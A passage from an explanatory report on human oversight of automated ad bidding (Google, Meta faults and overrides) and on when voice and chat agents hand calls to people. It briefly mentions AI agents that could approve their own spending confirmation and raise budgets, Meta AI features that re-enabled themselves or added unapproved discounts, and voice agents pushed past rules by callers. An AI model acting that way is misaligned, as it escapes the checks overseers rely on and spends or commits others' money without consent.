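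**A bid cap** sets the most the algorithm may bid for a click. With a cap of $1.50, the double-counting fault could have raised the bid by only 50%. A cap set in advance works even if nobody has noticed a problem, so it helps against sudden faults. But it doesn't limit the number of clicks, and it limits bids for valuable clicks as well as overpriced ones. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* advises against caps because they restrict the algorithm. Google offers them only for *portfolio strategies*, which can manage several campaigns together, and applies them only in search auctions.

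**A seasonality adjustment** lets people correct the predicted conversion rate for a chosen period. If a shop expects a three-day sale to raise its conversion rate by half, it can schedule that increase, and the bid in the example goes from $1.00 to $1.50. Bidding returns to normal afterwards. If the forecast is wrong and the sale attracts no extra buyers, each conversion may cost $75. Google's *About seasonality adjustments* recommends the adjustment for events of one to seven days and warns that it may work less well beyond 14, so it can't correct a lasting change in the business.

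**A data exclusion** makes the algorithm ignore clicks from a period when tracking was faulty. The period has to start before the fault did, because people may buy several days after they click. In the example in Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages*, the fault lasted from October 15 to 18 and customers took five days to buy, so the exclusion had to run from October 10 to 18. A data exclusion is the only one of these controls that deals with the cause of the bad bids, but it is slow. According to Google's *About data exclusions*, performance begins to stabilise after a few days, but may take one or two conversion cycles (the usual time between a click and its conversion, including any reporting delay) if the fault affected a week or more of clicks. Bidding continues in the meantime, so Google advises advertisers to adjust their targets and check their budgets. It also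 warns them not to remove an exclusion later, even if they have repaired the data.

**A budget limit** caps the total loss however bad the bids are, but it doesn't ensure that the money is well spent. If an advertiser lowers the budget in an emergency, Google starts to take the lower figure into account when showing the ads, but that day's spending limit stays at twice the highest budget the advertiser chose that day, according to Google's *How budget changes take effect*. Someone who types $500 instead of $50 and corrects it ten minutes later still has a limit of $1,000 until the next day.

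Google also offers a total budget for campaigns of 3 to 90 days, which limits spending over the whole campaign but not on any one day. A fault could in principle use up much of a $9,000, 90-day budget in a single day, whereas a $100 daily budget would limit that day's bill to $200.

**Pausing** a campaign keeps it out of new auctions. This works even if nobody knows what is wrong, and it doesn't depend on the algorithm learning anything. But it can't undo clicks people have already made, and it stops the good ads along with the bad. Restarting may also cause some instability, since Google lists reactivating a bid strategy among the reasons for a new learning period.

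Cutting the budget and pausing the campaign do the most to limit a loss, but they don't repair the bidding. An advertiser with a serious tracking fault will usually need one of them to limit the loss until a data exclusion repairs the bidding.

### Overriding a bid in Search Ads 360

None of these controls lets a person choose a particular bid, but Search Ads 360, Google's tool for managing campaigns on several search engines, sometimes does. Its *intraday* strategies set a maximum bid for each keyword, the search term an advertiser wants to appear beside, and update that bid during the day. A manager can see the maximum bid and replace it.

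A manual override lasts for 24 hours, according to Google's *Override an automatically set bid or budget for 24 hours*. The algorithm then resumes from the manual value. For example, if a manager raises the maximum bid from $1.00 to $3.00 at 9 a.m. on Monday for a product launch, the algorithm can't change it until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, when it starts from $3.00. The override can therefore keep affecting bids after it expires, so the manager should check on Tuesday that they are coming down.

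An override can fail or have only a partial effect. The manager has to change the bid in Search Ads 360, because a change made on the search engine's own site doesn't stop the algorithm, according to Google's *How to override a Search Ads 360 bid strategy's bid or budget*. Changing the bid for a group of ads has no effect on keywords that have their own maximum bids. An override also doesn't cover the percentage adjustments that raise or lower bids for certain devices, places or audiences.

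When auction-time bidding is on, nobody can override the bid. Google's *About bid strategy learning in Search Ads 360* states that the system ignores manual changes to the maximum bids of keywords and ad groups. A manager who doesn't know this might lower a bid during a fault, believe the problem is under control and lose several more hours. If a budget strategy sets the campaign's budget, the manager can still override that budget for 24 hours.

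An intraday strategy stores a bid that a person can inspect and replace, whereas an auction-time strategy calculates a new bid for each search and uses it only in that auction. A person can therefore supervise an auction-time strategy and intervene in how it runs, but can't approve each bid. A manager who wants control over individual bids has to give up auction-time bidding.

Setting one manual bid for every click can waste money. Suppose half of a shop's clicks come from people with a 3 percent chance of buying and half from people with a 1 percent chance. A manual bid of $1.00 suits the average click, but if the shop pays its full bid, a sale costs $33 in the first group and $100 in the second. Auction-time bids of $1.50 and 50 cents would bring the cost to $50 in both, provided the algorithm can tell the groups apart. So for most advertisers, giving up control over individual bids is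 probably worthwhile as long as the data are accurate.

Google also offered a compromise between manual and automated bidding called Enhanced CPC, which let advertisers set bids by hand while an algorithm adjusted them. Google withdrew it from search and display campaigns at the end of March 2025, and any campaigns that advertisers hadn't moved to another strategy went back to fully manual bids.

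### What an intervention costs

Sales lag behind clicks, so recent results look worse than they are. Suppose a campaign spends $500 a day and each day's clicks eventually bring ten sales, at a cost of $50 each. If only four of those sales come on the same day, the first report shows a cost of $125 per sale. A manager who responds by halving the target will cut bids in a campaign that is working as it should. Google's algorithm gives recent data less weight when customers take a long time to buy, as they do with cars, but a manager looking at the daily figures has to adjust for the delay unaided.

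Chance causes similar mistakes. Even without any delay, a campaign that averages ten sales a day will have six or fewer on about one day in eight, if customers buy independently of one another. The cost per sale on those days is at least $83, though nothing about the campaign has changed. An undated Google guide tells advertisers to avoid frequent changes but to investigate quickly if the cost per conversion rises by 80 percent, because a rise that large probably means a technical fault. In this campaign, chance alone would cause such a rise on about two days a month. In a campaign averaging 100 sales a day, it would almost never do so, so a sensible alarm threshold depends on the number of sales.

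The algorithm may also need to relearn after someone intervenes. Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* gives the learning period as up to about 50 conversions or three conversion cycles. If customers usually take ten days to buy, three cycles last 30 days. A manager who makes another change after a week won't know which change caused the results.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether changing a target starts the learning process. Its guide for Google Ads says that advertisers can change targets as often and by as much as they like without triggering a learning status or erasing what the algorithm has learned. *Allow a bid or budget strategy time to learn*, Google's guide for Search Ads 360, lists a changed target as one of the events that start learning. Differences between the products may explain part of the inconsistency. In either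 case, bids move soon after the change, but the advertiser has to wait at least one conversion cycle to judge the result.

Advertisers are right to wait after an unexplained bad day, but not when they know of a fault. Watching figures that don't depend on reported sales helps them detect faults. In the double-counting example, the reported cost per sale stays at $50 while the price of a click doubles, so an alarm on click prices would catch the fault but one on cost per sale would not. Comparing reported conversions with the shop's own order records would also reveal it.

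People can also act on information the algorithm lacks. Search Engine Land's *When Google's AI bidding breaks*, by the marketing consultant Benjamin Wenner, gives the example of a bestseller that is out of stock for two weeks while the algorithm keeps buying clicks for it. A manager who knows about the shortage can intervene before the conversion rate falls. Wenner also suggests treating a campaign as faulty if it has spent 80 percent of its daily budget by 10 a.m. or has been in its learning phase for more than two weeks. The article gives no data on how often these rules of thumb are right.

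### Meta's controls and AI agents

Meta, which sells ads on Facebook and Instagram, gives advertisers similar controls. They can set a goal for the average cost of a result or cap the bid in each auction, and they can change the budget or pause the ads. As with Smart Bidding, they don't choose each bid themselves. Meta also treats a daily budget as an average, but over a week instead of a month, and a significant edit can send its algorithm back into a learning phase.

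A control's name doesn't always show how strict it is. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) distinguishes a cost cap, which the algorithm should avoid exceeding, from a target CPA, around which the average may vary by perhaps 10 percent. Both apply to the average cost of a conversion, so neither limits individual bids as a bid cap does.

Software can also operate these controls. In Search Ads 360, an advertiser can write a rule that changes bids or budgets when certain conditions are met, and receive a report by email. The person approves the rule once and learns of each change afterwards. An AI agent that manages a campaign has more freedom because it can choose which setting to change, but it still adjusts the bidding algorithm's settings rather than placing each bid. An approval step can therefore make the agent wait before doubling a budget, but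 not before each bid.

The case for requiring approval is much stronger when an agent raises the target and the budget together than when it pauses a campaign, because a mistaken pause loses some sales, while raising both removes two protections at once. The approval also has to come from outside the agent. Some of the trading agents described earlier could complete their own confirmation step, and if an advertising agent could do the same, the only effective limit on its spending would be a budget it could change.

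## What happens when ad bidding goes wrong

Faults at Google and Meta have made their ad systems overspend advertisers' money, sometimes by tens of thousands of dollars in a few hours. The advertisers saw spending jump without a matching rise in sales, and had to work out whether the cause was their own settings, the market or the platform.

### Two faults in Google's Shopping ads

Shopping ads show a product's picture and price beside search results. On December 6, probably in 2017, advertisers began paying far too much for clicks on these ads in campaigns that used Google's Smart Bidding to reach a target return on ad spend. MediaPost's *Google Automation Hits Media Bidding Glitch, Plans To Reimburse Advertisers* doesn't give the year, but it uses the names Smart Bidding, which Google introduced in 2016, and AdWords, which Google dropped in 2018.

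One client of a search agency saw its bids on a group of keywords rise from 40 cents to $4. The agency checked its other clients with automated bidding and found that their click prices had all jumped in the same hour. This was good evidence of a fault at Google, since separate companies are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. An advertiser that could see only its own account couldn't have made this comparison.

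Google fixed the fault the same day and planned to credit the excess spending over the following weeks. Prices were too high for only a few hours, but MediaPost reports that advertisers had to pause their campaigns for 12 hours and go back to running search ads by hand. Pausing limited their losses but left them without automated bidding for half a day in the weeks before Christmas.

The second fault lasted nine hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, November 12, 2021, to 3 a.m. on Saturday. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads shopping ads bug results in huge CPC increased* reports that click prices rose by between 50 and more than 200 percent. On the US East Coast, the fault lasted from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., when few people would have been checking their campaigns. Google confirmed it publicly after 1 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday, at least seven hours after it ended, so an advertiser who waited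 for confirmation before pausing would have acted too late to avoid the higher prices.

Google's limit of twice the daily budget gave little protection because the fault continued past midnight on the East Coast. A campaign there with a $100 budget that had spent $90 by 9 p.m. could spend another $110 by midnight and $200 more by 6 a.m. It could lose $310 in nine hours without exceeding either day's limit.

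About two weeks later, Google began crediting the affected accounts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Issued Credits For Shopping Ads CPC Bug* (2021). One advertiser shared a notice of a credit Google had already applied, so apparently there was no need to file a claim. In the notice, Google blamed an "unexpected technical issue" but didn't explain what had failed.

Smaller faults followed. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads issue resulted in spend fluctuations* (2021) describes an advertiser who noticed an abnormal rise in spending over three hours on December 2, 2021, asked Google's chat support about it, and learned of a technical problem. In May 2022, Google said that a fault was inflating click prices in some campaigns outside the United States. Some advertisers put the increase at 300 or 400 percent, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads CPC Bug Inflates Click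 Prices By 300%+* (2022).

### Meta's Sunday failure

On Sunday, April 23, 2023, Meta's system used up many advertisers' daily budgets before most of their customers were awake. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* reports that the overspending lasted from roughly 2 to 8 a.m. Eastern time. Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA’s* quotes a statement in which Meta said it started at 4 a.m. Eastern and blamed "a problem with an automated system".

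Meta's sales staff told advertisers that the fault came at least partly from a feature called web-to-app optimisation, according to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*. Cost caps also stopped working, and the system paid very high prices for nearly worthless views.

The loss of the cost caps did so much damage because many advertisers relied on them to control spending. An advertiser might cap the cost of a sale at about $20 and set a daily budget far above what it expects to spend, so that the ads keep running if demand surges. On an ordinary day, few sales are available at that price, so spending stays low. Without the cap, the only limit was the daily budget, which Meta's rules allowed the company to exceed by 25 percent.

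One advertiser with a $50,000 daily budget normally spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday. By 9 a.m. one Sunday, the account had spent $60,000 and recorded no sales. A woman who sells homemade clothes had a budget of $10,000 and usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday. Meta's system spent $12,500, the most it was allowed to, according to AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error*.

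MediaPost, by contrast, reports that campaigns with cost caps were not affected. The caps may have failed only in accounts that used web-to-app optimisation. But losses like these are hard to explain if every cap worked.

Varos, an analytics company, found that about 36 percent of the 3,000 advertisers on its system paid at least twice the normal price per thousand views. Triple Whale, another analytics company, looked at roughly 2,300 American shops and found that they spent 147 percent more than on a typical Sunday, according to Silicon Republic. Neither sample is likely to represent all of Meta's advertisers, many of whom don't use analytics services.

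Advertisers seem to have recognised the problem before much of Meta's own staff did. AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base* reports that advertisers discussed it on Twitter that Sunday, and that one buyer reached three Meta representatives over the next few days, two of whom seemed to be hearing about it for the first time. According to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*, Meta's public status page showed a major disruption and didn't change to "resolved" until 7:40 p.m. Eastern time. By AdExchanger's account, the overspending had ended nearly 12 hours earlier.

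In the meantime, advertisers could pause their campaigns or keep them running and trust Meta to put things right. Pausing took the ads down during normal Sunday shopping hours, and some larger brands started campaigns to take advantage of the reduced competition, according to MediaPost. Meta had more control than the advertisers and temporarily shut down its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps and websites. Much of the overspending had occurred there.

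*Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers* reports that Meta told Gizmodo a "miscalibration" had affected some campaigns aimed at sales. Meta said it had no evidence of spending more than 25 percent above daily budgets, although early reports described accounts spending two or even four times their budgets. Even if Meta was right, its rules allowed very large losses because advertisers had never expected to spend their full budgets.

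Meta didn't alert the affected accounts. On May 2 it said some would receive compensation, and refunds began on May 12 in inconsistent amounts, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. Several agencies had been told to expect half to two-thirds of the day's spending back, probably as ad credit. AdExchanger's *There's A Lot Wrong With Google's And Meta's Non-Transparent 'Refund' Practices*, an opinion column, says Meta agreed after about three weeks to refund every affected account without requiring a claim.

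According to the column, Meta has since raised the most it may spend in one day from 125 percent of the daily budget to 150 percent in late 2023 and 175 percent in 2024. At 175 percent, the same fault could have cost the clothes seller $17,500. Advertisers who rely on a cost cap should probably still set a daily budget they can afford to lose.

### A training exercise that went live

On December 4, 2018, a Google team was showing trainees how to buy ads when a trainee submitted a live order, according to the BBC's *Google trainee puts up dummy advert by mistake*. For about 45 minutes, a blank yellow rectangle filled ad spaces on websites and apps in the United States and Australia.

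The order paid more than $20 per thousand views, enough to beat most other bidders. AdExchanger's *Multimillion-Dollar Oops!* confirmed at least $1.6 million in spending, or about $36,000 a minute, and its sources thought the total might exceed $10 million. The purchase ran through the buying account of The Iconic, an Australian fashion retailer. Google said the retailer was not responsible.

The bidding software bought views at the price it was given, as it would have for a real campaign, so Google's mistake didn't require a malfunction. Citigroup's trading algorithm had much the same role in the London error of 2022. A practice system that couldn't place live orders would have prevented Google's mistake, and a hard limit on total spending would have limited the loss.

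Publishers noticed at once because their revenue rose sharply. The ad management firm Mediavine saw hourly ad spending rise by 840 percent. Many publishers suspected malware and expected a dispute over payment, but Google said it would pay them and add safeguards.

### Faults and failed controls in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, Meta campaigns again spent their budgets at night. Advertisers told AdExchanger, in *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025), that the system sometimes used 150 percent or more of a daily budget in the first hour of the day, often between 1 and 2 a.m., leaving no money for the hours when their customers were shopping.

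Some campaigns also bought views from the wrong audience, which cost about $10 per thousand instead of the usual $30 to $60 but brought few buyers. Meta said it had fixed a few technical bugs and saw no further cause for concern, but six advertisers reported major new problems afterward. They found it almost impossible to get their money back because the ads had run.

Google had the opposite fault in May 2025, when campaigns that bid only for new customers stopped spending. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Spending Bug With New Customer Acquisition Since May 15* (2025) reports that Google acknowledged the fault but couldn't say when it would be fixed. Pausing the campaigns was no use because they had already stopped spending. The workaround was to bid for existing customers as well, according to PPC News Feed's *Google Ads Spend Drop Linked to Global Bidding Bug* (2025). This got the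 ads running again, but advertisers risked paying to reach people who would have bought anyway.

Other complaints in 2026 were about Meta settings that didn't do what advertisers expected. An agency found that features which alter ads with AI came back on after it had disabled them, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026). Meta said that advertisers could opt out of its AI creative tests at any time. *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, November 2026) described ads that offered discounts even though the advertiser had turned promotions off. These weren't bidding faults, but they are a reason to check the ads themselves after changing a setting.

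### What outside monitoring can catch

Advertisers can monitor a campaign with a script, a small program that reads the account's figures on a schedule. The script can send an email when something looks wrong, or pause the campaign automatically. The problems it catches depend on which figures it compares with their normal values.

| Fault | High spending for the hour | High price per click or view | Low spending for the hour | Few sales for the money |
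|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced clicks (Google, 2021) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but later |
| Overpriced views at night (Meta, 2023) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but later |
| Budget gone in the first hour (Meta, 2025) | Yes | Not necessarily | Later that day | Yes, but later |
| Cheap views with few buyers (Meta, 2025) | Not necessarily | No | No | Yes, but later |
| Ads stop running (Google, 2025) | No | No | Yes | No |

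No single alarm catches all five. The sales figure comes closest, but it is slow, and a tracking fault can make it wrong.

A script can only act on the figures it has received. Suppose the clothes seller had a script that checked her account every hour and paused it if she had spent $1,000 without a sale. If the $12,500 was spent evenly over six hours, spending passed $1,000 after about half an hour. With current figures, the script would have paused the account after one hour, when she had spent about $2,100. With figures three hours old, it would have paused the account after four hours, when she had spent about $8,300. An email at 3 a.m. would have been less useful unless it woke her.

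If the script had lacked the "without a sale" condition, it would also have taken the ads down on her best days, when an influencer had mentioned her clothes and she spent more than $5,000.

Scripts also depend on the platform they monitor. In the summer of 2024, a Google fault put some advertisers' products into other advertisers' accounts. Google fixed the ads on July 31 but withdrew certain reports on August 1, and most didn't return until August 4, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads recovers from major reporting glitch*. During another reporting fault one November, Google's scripts received the same wrong conversion figures as its reports. One client of the agency Seer Interactive had 865 extra conversions recorded. Google said the error wasn't supposed to affect automated bidding, but a script that compared spending with sales would have made the campaign look healthier than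 it was.

The platform's controls can fail too. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads is investigating problem affecting a ‘significant subset of users’* describes a fault that affected the spending controls. A shop's own order records don't depend on the platform, but they can't stop a campaign.

After an alarm goes off, somebody still has to find the cause. On August 17, 2026, Google changed how bidding works in campaigns that run short of budget. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Changes With Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget* reports Google's example of a campaign with a target of $10 per conversion that had been paying $5. It would now pay closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target. A script would have shown the cost per conversion doubling, as it might in a fault. Google had explained the change in an email beforehand, and the right response was to change the target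 rather than pause the campaign.

Advertisers' own changes can also hide a fault in the bidding system. Swipe Insight's *eComm Client Receives £178,230 Refund from Google After Bidding System Issue* describes a shop whose spending rose 76 percent in a day after its managers loosened their targets and added seasonality adjustments. Spending also rose 111 percent in some campaigns they hadn't changed, which suggested that their changes weren't the cause. Google's support staff first called this normal and closed the case, so the managers went to Google's sales team for large customers, and the shop eventually got the money back. This is one advertiser's account, but comparing changed and unchanged campaigns is a sensible way to tell a platform fault from a bad decision.

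Slow faults are probably the hardest to notice. According to the AdExchanger column, Google credited customers of its ad-buying software for spending that had gone wrong between July and December 2023, but never publicly explained the fault. An alarm that compares today's spending with last week's may miss an overcharge that was already present last week.

### Overrides when nothing is broken

Stopping a faulty campaign is different from correcting an algorithm that is working. Research on shops and hotels suggests that people often make results worse when they correct a working algorithm, although they sometimes know things the software doesn't.

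In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested how overrides affected profitability at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override its software's recommendations. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, where the software had little history to learn from, but reduced it for products with an established record.

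*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines why managers overrode pricing software during seven clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara. The software recommended markdowns, which managers could accept or replace with their own prices. Managers followed the advice more often when the software predicted that a product would sell out before the end of the sale. This suggests they were paying more attention to clearing stock than to revenue, which the software was designed to maximise. Two changes that made revenue more prominent led managers to follow the advice more often and increased revenue. Some of the earlier overrides therefore probably cost Zara money, though others may have been sound.

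In hotels, part of the difficulty is that changing a price takes effort. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied managers who decided whether to act on an algorithm's price recommendations. In their model, the algorithm's advice is biased to allow for managers' reluctance to change prices, and the resulting prices are worse than they could be. They estimate that full automation would bring gains, but this estimate depends on their model being right. Kesavan and Kushwaha, by contrast, measured the effect of overrides in an experiment.

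None of the three studies involved advertising, and their results may carry over only in part. A busy ad campaign resembles an established product, since the algorithm has plenty of recent data and a manager's hunch is unlikely to add much. A campaign for a new product is more like the car parts with growing sales, so a manager who knows about a launch or a shortage may well improve on the algorithm. But the shop and hotel managers made decisions about particular products or prices, while a manager using auction-time bidding can only change settings that affect many bids at once.

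Another difference is that Zara's tool was meant to increase Zara's revenue, while an ad platform earns more when the advertiser spends more, even though its algorithm works towards the advertiser's target. Advertisers therefore have a reason to set their own budgets and check the results against their own sales, even if they would do better to leave the daily bidding alone. The 5.77 percent loss measures the effect of routine corrections, so it is not evidence against a pause button. The Meta advertisers who lost a day's budget needed to intervene only once.

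## How a phone system decides to hand a call to a person

An advertiser has to notice overspending before pausing a campaign, but a caller harmed by a fault in a phone system is on the line the whole time and can often tell the system that something is wrong. The hard part is deciding when to transfer the caller to an employee, which is called *handover* or escalation. If the system transfers calls too readily, employees do work it could have done itself, and if it waits too long, it wastes the caller's time or gives them a wrong answer.

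### From keypad menus to voice agents

With a keypad menu, the caller mostly decides when to be handed to a person. The caller presses the number for an option that leads to one, or a reserved key, often zero.

Speech recognition made the decision harder because the system could misunderstand the caller. A recogniser produces a list of guesses at what the caller said, each with a confidence score. Horvitz and Paek studied one such system in *Complementary computing* (2007), Microsoft's VoiceDialer, which tried to match a spoken name to one of more than 20,000 entries in the company directory. It could ask the caller to choose between its best guesses or to spell the name. It transferred the call to a receptionist after a set number of mistakes, or when it concluded that the name wasn't in the directory. Callers could also press 0, # or * to be transferred.

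*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) describes two main designs for phone agents built on language models. In a cascade, the language model works only with text, and separate programs convert between speech and text. In a speech-to-speech system, one model takes in and produces sound. The design affects handover because in a cascade another program can search the transcript for a request for a person, or for a word such as "fraud", before the model answers. A speech-to-speech model produces no transcript, so the company needs a separate one or has to rely on the model to notice these cues.

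A phone system may hand a call to a person for several reasons. The caller may ask for one. The system may fail repeatedly, for example by mishearing an account number twice, though it can count only the failures it detects. It may also transfer the call when its confidence is low, before anything has visibly gone wrong. A company can require a transfer for certain topics, such as billing disputes, however likely the system is to handle them successfully. The system may also detect distress in the caller's words or voice, but this tends to happen late because frustration builds up while other things are failing.

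### Handover as a tool the model may call

In one current system, described in Twilio's developer guide *Escalate to a human agent*, handover is a *tool*, meaning software that a language model can choose to run, like one for looking up an order. Under Twilio's sample instructions, the model should escalate if the customer asks for a person or expresses frustration, if two attempts haven't solved the problem, or if the conversation involves billing disputes or account security.

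Suppose a caller disputes a charge. The model calls the handoff tool with a written reason. The tool assembles a package containing identifiers for the conversation and the customer's profile, and any labels the developer defined, such as department and priority. After the model's last reply has played, the software ends the automated session and passes on the package. Twilio then sends the call to a workflow that routes it to the company's staff.

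In this design, the language model judges whether any of the conditions is met. The limit of two attempts is only a sentence in its instructions, so the model can lose count or treat a third attempt as a new problem. Some of the trading agents described earlier had the same weakness because their limits also existed only in their instructions. A developer could avoid it by writing code that counts failed attempts and transfers the call after the second. Twilio suggests testing the design by contacting the agent and asking for a person, which checks only the easiest trigger.

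*VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested 11 voice agents on simulated calls. The agents had to offer to freeze a lost or stolen bank card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents handled only 1 of 33 calls correctly. The rule wasn't about handover, but an insistent caller could probably push a model past an instruction to escalate in much the same way.

Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* describes a default in which a classifier recognises a caller's request for a person and the system transfers the call at once, bypassing the model's other instructions. Salesforce considers this a limitation because the AI agent can't collect information first. The guide explains how to allow the transfer only after the caller has given an email address or the AI agent has opened a support case.

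These conditions save employees time but can keep a caller from reaching a person. In *τ-Voice* (2026), another benchmark with simulated callers, voice agents failed to take down names and email addresses even when callers spelled them letter by letter. An agent with that weakness could keep asking for the address and never transfer the call. It would be safer to ask once and then transfer the caller regardless.

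### When another attempt is worth making

Suppose the machine would succeed with probability *p*, and success costs nothing extra. A failed attempt costs *F* in wasted time and goodwill, and the call then goes to a person anyway, which costs *H*. Handing over immediately costs *H*. Letting the machine try costs, on average,

(1 − p)(F + H)

so handing over is cheaper when

H < (1 − p)(F + H)

The right side equals F + H − p(F + H). Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives p(F + H) < F, so the system should hand over when

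p < F / (F + H)

If F is $4 and H is $6, the threshold is 0.40. For a call with a 35 percent chance of success, letting the machine try costs $6.50 on average, so a $6 transfer is better. If a long queue raises H to $10, the threshold falls to about 0.29. Trying now costs $9.10 on average and a transfer costs $10, so the machine should keep the call, even though its chance of success is still 35 percent.

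F covers only the next attempt. The time a caller has already lost can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect the comparison. Earlier failures still matter because they suggest that *p* is low.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a more general threshold of 1 − (cost of a person / cost of an error). If every error costs F + H, this gives the same formula. But some errors aren't caught during the call, so the caller is never passed to a person. A caller who is told about a refund policy that doesn't exist may hang up satisfied, and correcting the mistake later may cost $50. If a human call costs $6, the threshold is 1 − 6/50, so the machine should answer only if it is at least 88% likely to be right.

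The result also depends on whose costs the company counts. If the caller bears most of the $50 and the company counts only its own loss of $5, a $6 human call never looks worthwhile, even when the machine is certain to fail.

### Predicting that a call will fail

Using the formula requires an estimate of *p* while there is still time to act on it. Researchers at AT&T tried to produce one for How May I Help You, a system that let callers say what they wanted in their own words. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) used 4,692 calls from real customers. Although the paper is dated 2011, the research came before the VoiceDialer study, which cites AT&T's earlier reports of it.

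An employee monitored each call and could take over. In about a third of the calls, the employee stepped in, the caller hung up or the system completed the wrong task. A learning program looked for if-then rules that would predict these failures from signs such as the length of the caller's answers and the system's confidence in its interpretation.

Guessing that every call would succeed was right 67 percent of the time. The rules were right about 70 percent of the time after one exchange between system and caller, and 79 percent after two. After two exchanges, they flagged about half of the calls that would go wrong, and roughly four in five of the flagged calls did go wrong. Nearly all calls were over within five exchanges, so a warning after the second left little time.

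In a test on 867 calls, the rules flagged only 5.9 percent of the successful ones, so they would have caused few needless handovers. But they missed 68.5 percent of the calls in which the system completed the wrong task. In one such call, a customer wanted to know the amount of a bill. The system took this as a request to bill a call to another number, asked for the number and finished by thanking the customer, with no sign in the exchange that it had failed.

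Walker and colleagues then trained a second set of rules on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls. These rules caught 79 percent of the wrong-task calls but also flagged 39 percent of the successful ones. At those rates, they would flag about 226 of the 582 successful calls and 85 of the 108 wrong-task calls in the original test. Transferring all 311 at $6 each would cost $1,866 and prevent 85 errors, so it would save money only if an error costs more than about $22.

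The same test shows why a company shouldn't judge its phone system by the *containment rate*, the share of calls that end without reaching a person. The AT&T system had a containment rate of 88 percent, because the employee took over only 104 of the 867 calls, but the system completed the right task in 67 percent of the calls. In the other contained calls, the caller hung up or the system completed the wrong task.

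### Taking the queue into account

Horvitz and Paek considered whether anyone was free to take the call, which AT&T's predictor didn't do. They used logs of about 60,000 VoiceDialer sessions. VoiceDialer connected the caller to the right person in 45 percent of sessions. In 25 percent the caller asked for an operator, and in 13 percent the caller hung up. The system transferred the rest, 12 percent after too many mistakes and 6 percent because it couldn't find the name.

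Horvitz and Paek trained models to estimate, at each step of a call, how it would end and how long that would take. The models predicted the ending correctly 86 percent of the time at the first step and 69 percent at the third. At every step, their accuracy was at least 15 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the most common ending.

Their rule compares the expected time if the caller stays with the machine, including any later wait for an operator, with the wait for an operator now. Suppose a caller has a 60 percent chance of success after 20 more seconds, and a 40 percent chance of failing after 40 seconds and then joining the queue. If the queue takes *w* seconds, staying with the machine takes on average

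0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (40 + w) = 28 + 0.4w

An immediate transfer takes *w* seconds, the wait in the queue. Transferring the caller and continuing to try take equally long when that wait is about 47 seconds, so the system should transfer the caller if the wait is shorter and keep trying if it is longer.

Horvitz and Paek replayed logged calls under this rule and found that it would have shortened the calls on average, assuming waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds. With no queue, the rule transferred every caller immediately, because it counted the caller's time but not the receptionist's wages. They proposed a fuller version that puts a price on wages, frustration and lost callers, but they didn't measure those prices.

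The simulation was also based on the assumptions that receptionists always solve the problem at once and that extra transfers don't lengthen the queue. Paek and Horvitz (2004), in *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, had already combined failure prediction with models of call volume and service time, which is one way to avoid the second assumption.

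### Tests of current agents

A test of handover has to check both whether the customer needed a person and whether the agent provided one. *SCOPE* (2026) scores customer-service replies this way, counting both needless and missed handovers as errors. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as a handover, but giving out a phone number doesn't. This is sensible, because otherwise an agent could pass by telling customers to get help somewhere else.

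*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports handover precision and recall above 90 percent for a language-model agent that questions distressed customers and routes them to the right help. Fewer than one in ten of the agent's handovers were unnecessary, and it missed fewer than one in ten of the handovers that customers needed.

The share of handovers that are needless could be much higher in ordinary use than in the test. Suppose half the test customers need a person, and the agent transfers 90 percent of them and 10 percent of the others. Nine in ten of its handovers are justified. If only 50 of 1,000 callers need a person in ordinary use, the same agent transfers 45 of them but also 95 who don't, so about two-thirds of its handovers are needless.

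Evidence from real customers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a text-chat agent there in August 2024. Software monitored the agent's chats and alerted a worker when it detected a problem the agent couldn't solve or a frustrated customer. Workers could also step in on their own judgement. The study compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled from start to finish:

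| How the chat reached a person | Share of chats | Duration | Rating out of 5 | Customers who came back within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |

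Handovers for frustration came later in the chat than the others and had the worst results. Wang and colleagues conclude that stepping in early helps. This is plausible, but these customers were by definition upset, and the similar chats used for comparison may have involved calmer people. A fairer test would randomly assign customers to be transferred either at the first sign of frustration or later.

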